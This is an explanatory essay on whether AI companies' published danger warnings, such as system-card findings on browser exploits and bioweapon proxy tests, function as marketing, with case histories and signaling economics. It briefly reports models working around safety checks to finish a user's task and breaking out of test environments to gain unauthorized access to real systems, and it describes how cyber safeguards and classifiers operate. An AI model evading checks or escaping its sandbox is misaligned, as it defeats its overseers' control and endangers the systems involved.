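# AI danger warnings as advertising: the "criti-hype" argument and the evidence

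## What a dangerous capability finding is, and what "criti-hype" means

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology, or a warning about it, that accepts inflated claims about the technology and so reinforces them. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 to describe outside critics who repeated companies' boasts in a worried tone. By 2026 writers were applying it to artificial intelligence (AI) companies' warnings about their own products. When a company reports that its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, so critics conclude that such warnings work as advertising.

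The warnings come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their warnings range from forecasts of human extinction to tables of test scores. A dangerous capability finding is a published test result indicating that a model can do, or help people do, something seriously harmful. A misbehavior finding concerns what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported both kinds of finding about one model. It could write working attacks on browser software, and in rare cases it had worked around safety checks to finish a user's task.

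### How a developer tests for danger

Developers publish many of these findings in a system card, a document that comes out with a new model and reports the tests for capability, danger and behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable has safeguards that block risky requests, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

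To find out what a model can do, testers have to stop it from refusing. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biology testing on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. It ran its main cyber tests with safeguards off. The scores measure the underlying model, not the product an ordinary subscriber gets.

Cyber tests are easier to grade because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In one, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of the machine. The model had five tries at each category and produced 245 full exploits in 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test setup left out the browser's process sandbox and other defenses, and the next version of Firefox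 had already fixed the flaws. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, several defenses stayed on, and the model reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs.

Biology is harder to test, because nobody can ask a volunteer to make a pathogen. Anthropic used proxy tests instead. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic intends to retire that test because it doubts that the scores are a good measure of whether the designs would work biologically.

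None of these numbers measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. A model can answer virology questions better than experts and still be little help to someone who cannot follow its advice or spot its mistakes. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring uplift, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on an earlier model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The uplift is the gap between the groups' grades. The institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it compared.

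Anthropic also asks specialists to rate uplift directly, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely, the chemistry result depends heavily on which experts the company asked.

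### Thresholds, safeguards and restricted release

A developer makes decisions by comparing such results with thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Cyber risk also has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods, but large operations still need people. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2.

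The comparison takes judgment, since no single score equals CB-1. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, and treats its strongest models as having done so as a precaution. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise treated that model as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2, including poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack.

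Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and can change them. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

Crossing or nearing a threshold triggers safeguards. For CB-1 these include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cyberattacks, then a second model decides whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and Anthropic concludes that it gives no uplift over the older model. These classifiers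 also block some harmless work.

The other response is restricted release, which means giving a model only to selected users, often after checking who they are. Only vetted individuals and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. The general public can buy Fable 5.1, which is much less dangerous than the model in the findings.

### Who reads the findings

Government officials are part of the audience for dangerous capability findings. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework that documents how its risk testing meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer under such rules cannot simply choose to say nothing about danger, which complicates the idea that it publishes findings for publicity.

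Customers meet the same material in launch announcements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day as the Opus 5.5 system card, describes a tester moving 680,000 lines of code in under a day and promises the safeguards developed for "our most capable models". Six days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explained that this cheaper model was the first of its line to get such cyber safeguards because its cyber skills were comparable to those of Opus 5. A buyer can easily take that as a sign of how the model ranks, and at least one journalist did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, presented the restrictions as ones that Anthropic had reserved for its best models.

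Reporters bring news of AI dangers to people who will never read a system card. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* relayed the company's statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. This was a misuse report, a developer's account of how people tried to use its models, rather than a test result, but a viewer would hardly notice the difference. Investors also follow this news, and by October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking toward stock-market listings.

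The company that sells the model also runs most of the tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside testers need the company's cooperation to see a model before release, and they work within its terms. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

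It is not obvious whether this conflict of interest leads sellers to understate danger or exaggerate it. They have reason to understate it, since a worse finding means more safeguards and fewer users. The criti-hype argument depends on sellers also having a reason to exaggerate it.

### How the word changed its meaning

Vinsel defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype," a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The critic believes a company's account of what its product can do and repeats it with alarm instead of enthusiasm. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta's technology is extraordinarily good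 at making people buy things. Anyone who warns that Meta controls minds endorses that claim without adding any evidence for it.

Vinsel was arguing against the critics, and he was still doing so in a 2024 essay. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the essay says that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology, then choose to study fashionable inventions that few people use and that aren't yet hurting anyone. But Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduced a podcast conversation with Vinsel, had already described talk of ruinous technology as what people tell you "when they're selling something."

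In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. Seymour applied Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to both, as did Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech." In this version, the warnings come from insiders instead of outside critics, and their purpose is promotion.

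The change makes the charge of criti-hype harder to prove. The critics Vinsel described had borrowed their claims, so pointing out the source was a fair reply. A developer that reports 245 working exploits has run the test. Anyone who calls that report criti-hype has to show that the number, or the company's interpretation of it, is inflated, because inflation is part of the word's meaning. The essays of autumn 2026 also mostly criticize forecasts of extinction, which no existing test can confirm or refute, and discuss system cards much less.

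The critics do not all make the same accusation. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that doomsday talk is part of the industry's pitch, "intentional or not", but allows that the risks may be real. Seymour, in Jacobin, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks they are wrong because a language model has no goals of its own that could turn it against people. Jones alleges both error and self-promotion. Evidence that warnings help sales would show that they have a promotional effect, but not whether anyone intends that effect or whether the warnings are true.

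### Distraction, regulatory capture and exaggeration

Critics of AI hype tend to make several complaints at once. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who are themselves hostile to the industry, list the charges that AI is snake oil, that doom talk is advertising, and that the whole business is a bubble or a con. They find the vocabulary of hype inadequate to describe what is going on. Three other charges often accompany criti-hype and need different evidence.

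One charge is that danger warnings distract from AI's other problems. Ball (2026) makes it in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Jones suggests that talk of extinction may mask everyday harms such as copyright theft. The political scientist Jascha Bareis explained the reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*. He argued that public attention is scarce, and that even hostile discussion of a spectacular claim uses up attention that older and duller problems need. This charge is about newspapers and politics, so it could be true even of a warning that drove away all the company's customers.

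Regulatory capture means that an industry gets public rules, or the officials who apply them, to serve its own interests. In the familiar version, large firms welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes something closer to the reverse. He argues that grand promises about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful stewards of the future. In the interview with Hendrix, he extended this argument to warnings of danger, which he thinks make the technology seem inevitable and leave the state to adapt. The first version would lead to more rules and the second to fewer, so the evidence for either lies in lobbying records and legislation rather than sales figures.

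Plain exaggeration, the simplest of the three, is a claim that goes further than the evidence. Ball also makes this charge, arguing that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working in it makes them less reliable. Readers can often check a test result for exaggeration by comparing the headline with the detail. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the chapter on the tests, the company writes that the capabilities "may cross" that threshold and that it treats them as having crossed it out of caution. Someone who reads only the summary comes away with a firmer finding than the tests support, whether or not that helps Anthropic sell subscriptions.

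## The argument that danger warnings sell AI models, premise by premise

Critics usually put the criti-hype argument in a line or two. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely manage some work emails. Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and a reader can accept the early ones and reject the later ones:

1. A dangerous capability finding makes readers think the model is more capable than they had thought.
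2. Some of those readers pay for capability, as customers or as investors.
3. The developer gains more from them than the warning costs it.
4. Developers expect this gain, and the expectation affects which dangers they look for or which results they publish.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model can write working attacks on a web browser. The head of security at a bank reads the report, concludes that the model must also be good at finding flaws in the bank's own software, and buys access. This is a promotional effect, and it requires only the first two premises. But if the report also leads the developer to withhold the model from most customers, or leads a legislature to restrict it, the lost sales could exceed what the bank pays. The warning brings a net benefit only if the gain is larger than the loss. Even then, the developer may have published the report because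 a law required it. Under the fourth premise, the benefit becomes an incentive because managers foresee it and act on it, for example by paying for more cyber tests than they otherwise would, or by moving the number of exploits to the top of the launch announcement.

The report can be true and still work as advertising. The bank gets what it paid for only if the model can write the attacks, so a true finding works as advertising at least as well as an invented one, and for longer. Everyone involved can also be sincere. The researchers who ran the tests could be frightened by the results while a marketing department decides which ones to feature.

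Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys and sales figures can show what readers conclude and what they buy. Judging whether the gain exceeds the cost would require the company's accounts and a good estimate of how it would have done without the warning. Evidence of what managers expected is in internal documents and conversations that outsiders rarely see. Critics often infer motive directly from surveys and sales figures.

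### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

People were making the charge years before ChatGPT. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because it worried about malicious uses, and it published a much smaller version instead. Journalists turned this into a story about AI research that was too dangerous to release. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argues for full release and describes the flurry of coverage and the arguments on Twitter and Reddit. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*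 defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people relied on social media for the truth.

GPT-2 clearly impressed people, but it is harder to say whether the warning did. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which discusses the accusations of hype, a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems recalls searching through a model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. The writer was shocked when GPT-2 produced a whole story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI had published its samples and its warning together, so we can't tell from this reaction which one raised readers' opinion of the model. A proper test would show the same results to two groups of readers and give the warning to only one.

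OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Alongside a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), it published a report on the experience so far. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the report said that partners' research had confirmed GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and very difficult to detect, but that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had already replicated the full model. According to the company's six-month timeline, Hugging Face also decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model, Grover. In November 2019 OpenAI published the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with its code and weights. Larger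 models had come out since August, but the company wanted to finish its plan as a test case for others.

The capability behind the warning was therefore real, but the misuse that OpenAI feared had not shown up after six months. The episode is weaker evidence about advertising than critics tend to assume. The warning brought OpenAI a great deal of press coverage, but five groups caught up while it held the model back, and it eventually gave the model away. Any return had to come later, through its reputation with investors or recruits.

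### From the extinction statement to "fear-based marketing"

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a 22-word sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected replies. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing, but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well. Bluffing requires intent, so his two remarks are consistent only if the statement has the effect of a bluff whatever its signatories believe.

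Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued two months earlier that the startups selling AI wanted the public to be afraid of it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* described a benefit to individuals instead. According to the essay, a cynic might point out that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press and their image as futurist gurus by warning about AI, though both might believe their warnings. They could benefit this way even if the warnings improved nobody's opinion of any particular model.

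The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard predictions that AI will soon take over people's jobs as a form of advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree, but argue that the advertising is aimed at investors and at companies that would like to replace workers with tools, while workers hear a threat. The same reasoning answers one objection to the criti-hype argument, that frightening the public is a poor way to win it over, because the people a warning frightens need not be the ones who invest in AI or buy it.

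Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the charge against a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and had offered it only to selected customers. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman called this "incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million, but only to customers the seller picks. In this analogy, customers are buying protection, and the seller's selectiveness is part of the appeal. Altman also acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real, and said that fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of one supposedly trustworthy group.

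Altman knows the business, but he was criticizing a rival's most talked-about product, and he has issued many warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also signed the 2023 statement, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he later compared the work to the Manhattan Project.

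By August 2026 Sam Altman was complaining that the industry's talk of destroying the world and wiping out jobs made AI look terrifying, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). Fear could be both incredible marketing and bad for business if the gains and losses fall on different companies. A developer that warns about its own model keeps the customers the warning brings in, while the public's dislike of AI hurts every developer. Each company would then have reason to warn more than is good for the industry as a whole.

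Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, makes nearly the whole argument. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalls that Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release, that its valuation then leapt, and that two months later it put the model on general sale with guardrails. He points out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to Anthropic, and he sums up their practice over seven years as "scare, hype, release."

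If the same people repeatedly hold a model back and then release it, that is some evidence of motive. But cautious people would do the same, holding a model back until they had safeguards. As with the later Fable 5.1, selling a version with guardrails does not show that the version without them was harmless. A valuation that rises after a warning may also have risen for another reason.

### The warnings of September 2026

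Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in seven posts on X on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer, both companies had disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo put the thread's views at 169 million by September 13, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike had drawn when he left OpenAI earlier.

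*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo observes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Critics made the charge anyway, some more strongly than others. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about escaping agents and predictions of disaster generate press and impress potential investors. The essay's full title includes the alleged motive, "So It Can Fill Its Pockets." Richard Seymour, who grants the two men's sincerity, argues in Jacobin that the risk itself justifies the product, because if conscientious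 people don't build it, worse people will. He notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, soon after Google bought DeepMind, a rival lab. On his account, the warning promotes a company as the right owner of a dangerous technology much more than it promotes the quality of any one model. A caption with his essay adds that the warnings have not hurt business. This is a weak claim about net benefit, because a company whose sales are growing fast can lose some customers to fear without anyone noticing.

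Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause in AI development. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing is more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He concludes that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, but does not show that any investor reasoned this way. His view needs only the first two premises, and he leaves the question of motive open.

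Other skeptics thought Coxon's prediction was wrong but honest. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim preposterous and blames the culture of the AI companies, which he thinks had influenced Coxon. Marcus (2026), who accuses Anthropic of manipulating the press over Mythos, also rejects the prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. But he defends Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, against attacks on his character, and values the thread as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

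### Does a dangerous model look like a good one?

Even Seymour grants that it is a strange publicity gambit for an industry to announce that its product could wipe out humanity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in their philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, that executives have typically played risks down, for example in the tobacco and energy industries.

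The comparison with tobacco works for some dangers and not for others. No one buys cigarettes because they cause cancer, so the danger is purely a defect. A tendency to deceive users is also a defect, and a developer gains little by advertising it. But defenders want the ability to find software flaws as much as attackers do. The tobacco precedent therefore counts against the argument mainly where the harmful trait has no legitimate use. A model's escape from a test environment is a mixed case. It takes skill, which may impress an investor, but it also shows that the model does things nobody asked for, which ought to worry a customer.

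Paid advertising is another test of whether danger sells. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The ads he describes promote AI as a way to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies that buy airtime evidently expect the public to respond to offers of help with daily life. If danger sells, it probably sells to a narrower audience, such as corporate security departments and investors.

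Extinction forecasts are poor advertising for a particular model, even to that audience. Coxon's warning is about future systems and covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't help a customer choose between their current models. At most it could draw money into the industry as a whole. Customers can, however, use a count of working exploits to rank models. The first two premises are therefore more plausible for the test results in system cards than for the extinction forecasts that drew most of the criticism in September.

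### Whether risk talk brought in the investment

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. In their reconstruction, such talk has four alleged effects, and the first is more hype and investment. They divide this claim into three questions.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that risk talk caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry. Extra investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them. They add that writing about AI risk does not always portray an all-powerful machine, and cite research on the misuse of language models to make biological weapons.

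Their explanation is a good reply to arguments from timing. It covers the money that followed the 2023 letter, and Anthropic's valuation may likewise have risen after Mythos for reasons unconnected with the warning. It is a weaker reply to the claim that danger impresses buyers. In a total for the whole industry, the effect of ChatGPT would hide almost any other. A warning might also win one developer a contract that would otherwise have gone to another, which would leave the total unchanged. The philosophers ran no test of their own, so by "no evidence" they mean that they knew of none. Their example of modest risk talk, about biological weapons, is close to the dangerous capability findings for which the promotional effect is most plausible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and so has some stake in the answer.

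### What a warning puts at risk

According to the same analysis, deliberately stressing future dangers is a risky strategy for AI companies, because worried voters and officials are likely to want more regulation now. An example came within a day in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence because "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, as Fortune reported. Current Affairs published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Both responses take the warning at face value. If enough legislators did the same, the developers would lose far more than they could gain from publicity, just before their planned stock-market listings.

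Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written in support of AI safety, thinks this settles the matter. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate scheme. His argument is strongest against a deliberate campaign of extinction forecasts, which invite a ban on the whole product line. But a company could still make that bad bet, because publicity arrives overnight and benefits the company that speaks, while regulation may take years, may never come, and would affect competitors too. Sanders had promised only a bill, which was still far from becoming law. A test result in a system card also provokes a milder reaction than a forecast of extinction, so the trade-off between publicity and regulation may differ for the two kinds of warning.

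### People who warn and have nothing to sell

Alexander also points to people who give the same warnings but don't own an AI company. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

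Company leaders, too, worried about AI before their companies existed. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology.

These facts seriously weaken the version of the charge in Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. People were telling that story before the present industry existed. New Lines Magazine traces it to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The industry may still have amplified it. A survey of academics shows that a person can hold the belief without a commercial motive, but it does not measure the promotional effect when a company with a product repeats the belief to investors. The incentive could work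 even if nobody changes their mind. If investors prefer founders who talk about enormous power and enormous danger, founders who are sincerely worried will raise more money than those who say little, and their companies will grow faster.

*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Personal profit is therefore an unlikely motive, and a warning is generally more believable when it costs the speaker money. His thread was also an odd advertisement for Anthropic, because it accused a company that has long presented itself as the responsible developer of acting irresponsibly. But Coxon's denial has similar limits. He can speak only for himself and for what he saw of his colleagues. He could not know what investors would make of his posts, which could impress them even if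 he was sincere.

There is less evidence about what the companies choose to publish. Swoboda and colleagues cite a whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The philosophers take this as a sign that the company would rather limit talk of harm than exploit it. If the allegation is true, it would also fit a company that publishes dangers that make its models look impressive and keeps quiet about its own lapses.

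In one anecdote, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, apparently did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise money. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would coordinate with an international body. As Hedley recalled it, Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise more money. But Hedley was proposing cooperation with rivals, which is harder to sell to investors than a powerful model, and the publicity over GPT-2 came two years later.

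## When a warning is more believable than a boast

The first premise of the criti-hype argument is that finding a dangerous capability in a model makes readers think more highly of the model. That reaction can be reasonable. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when a buyer should believe a seller who has reason to exaggerate, and some danger warnings meet their conditions better than others. The theory assumes careful readers who understand the seller's incentives. Real customers may be more gullible or more suspicious, and experiments on product warnings are a better guide to how they react.

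### Why boasts carry little information

Cheap talk is a claim that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard account of how much it can convey. In the paper's model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as how good a product is, and says something about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's in effect divides the range of possibilities into blocks and reveals only which block the truth falls in. The sender can convey more when their interests are closer.

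Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to guess it correctly, the developer wants the guess to be 10 points too high, and both mind large misses much more than small ones. The developer can then credibly convey only whether the quality is below or above 30. A buyer who hears "below" guesses 15, and one who hears "above" guesses 65. If the quality is exactly 30, the developer would like the guess to be 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer instead wants the guess to be 25 points too high, the cutoff falls to 0 and the buyer learns nothing from the developer's statements.

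A company looking for customers usually wants them to think its model is excellent whether or not it is, so in theory its boasts carry no information. In laboratory games that test this theory, people tell the truth more often than it predicts, so a real company's boast may carry a little information.

An exception relevant to danger warnings comes from *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014), which analyzes sellers who talk up one feature of a product without proof. Buyers who care about that feature become more interested, while others infer that the product is relatively weak in the features they care about, and leave. According to the paper, this helps the seller when a sale was unlikely to begin with, because there are then more buyers to attract than to lose. A developer that talks about its model's skill at breaking into software might similarly attract security departments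 and put off schools. Buyers could then learn what the model is relatively good at, even from a warning that takes nothing to issue. They would learn less if the same announcement also praised everything else about the model.

### How far a warning should move a buyer's opinion

An invented example shows why a warning can be more persuasive than a boast, and how it can lose that advantage. Buyers start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's new model is exceptional. Developers with exceptional models are "strong" and the rest are "ordinary". Nearly all developers boast when they launch a model, but at first ordinary developers seldom issue warnings.

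| What the developer does | Share of strong developers | Share of ordinary developers | Buyer's belief that the model is exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Warns, while few ordinary developers do | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Warns, once most ordinary developers do | 90% | 80% | 22% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers are strong and 800 are ordinary. At the rates in the table, 190 strong and 720 ordinary developers boast, so the chance that a developer who boasts is strong is 190 out of 910, or 21 percent. Warnings come from 180 strong developers and only 240 ordinary ones, so a buyer who hears one should raise the estimate to 180 out of 420, or 43 percent. Once 80 percent of ordinary developers have learned to warn, warnings come from 640 ordinary developers and the same 180 strong ones, and the estimate falls to 22 percent.

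The result depends on how much more often strong developers warn than ordinary ones. Strong developers warn three times as often in the second row, but only 1.125 times as often in the third. Making the warning more alarming has no effect unless ordinary developers would hesitate to go that far. Even in the favorable case, the buyer should think the model is probably ordinary.

The third row is a problem for anyone who plans to use warnings as advertising, because if the warnings work, competitors will copy them until they stop working. Job applications offer a parallel. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article on hiring and entrepreneurship, explains that a candidate's materials are informative to the extent that some people need more knowledge and effort than others to produce them, and that generative AI makes them much easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated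 a labor market in which language models had made written applications useless as evidence of ability. Simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

Something similar may happen to system cards. When every frontier developer publishes one, partly because regulators expect it, a reader learns little about a model just from seeing that its card discusses biological weapons, and has to look at the results.

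### Statements against interest

Ordinary developers might hesitate to warn of danger because warnings can hurt them. People tend to trust a statement against interest, meaning one that would damage the speaker if believed, because the speaker seems to have no reason to invent it. American courts accept some second-hand testimony for this reason.

A finding that a model has dangerous capabilities can hurt or help its developer, depending on who reads it. A legislator may see 245 working browser exploits as a reason to restrict the model, while the bank's head of security in the earlier example sees them as a reason to buy it. If the developer cares more about the bank's reaction, the finding is closer to a boast.

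Almost nobody wants a model that deceives its users, so a careful reader should believe a developer's admission that its model misled people more readily than its announcement that the model can attack browsers.

### Why holding a model back does not show that it is strong

A developer can also do something expensive, such as withholding the model from most customers. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) provided the theoretical model for this kind of costly signal, with education as the signal. In the version that *Signaling to Experts* starts from, education is pure waste, but it is harder for less productive workers, so employers can learn something from it. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 100, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 40 in pay for an able worker and 120 for a less able one. Only the able worker enrolls, and an employer who sees the degree can infer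 ability even if the course taught nothing.

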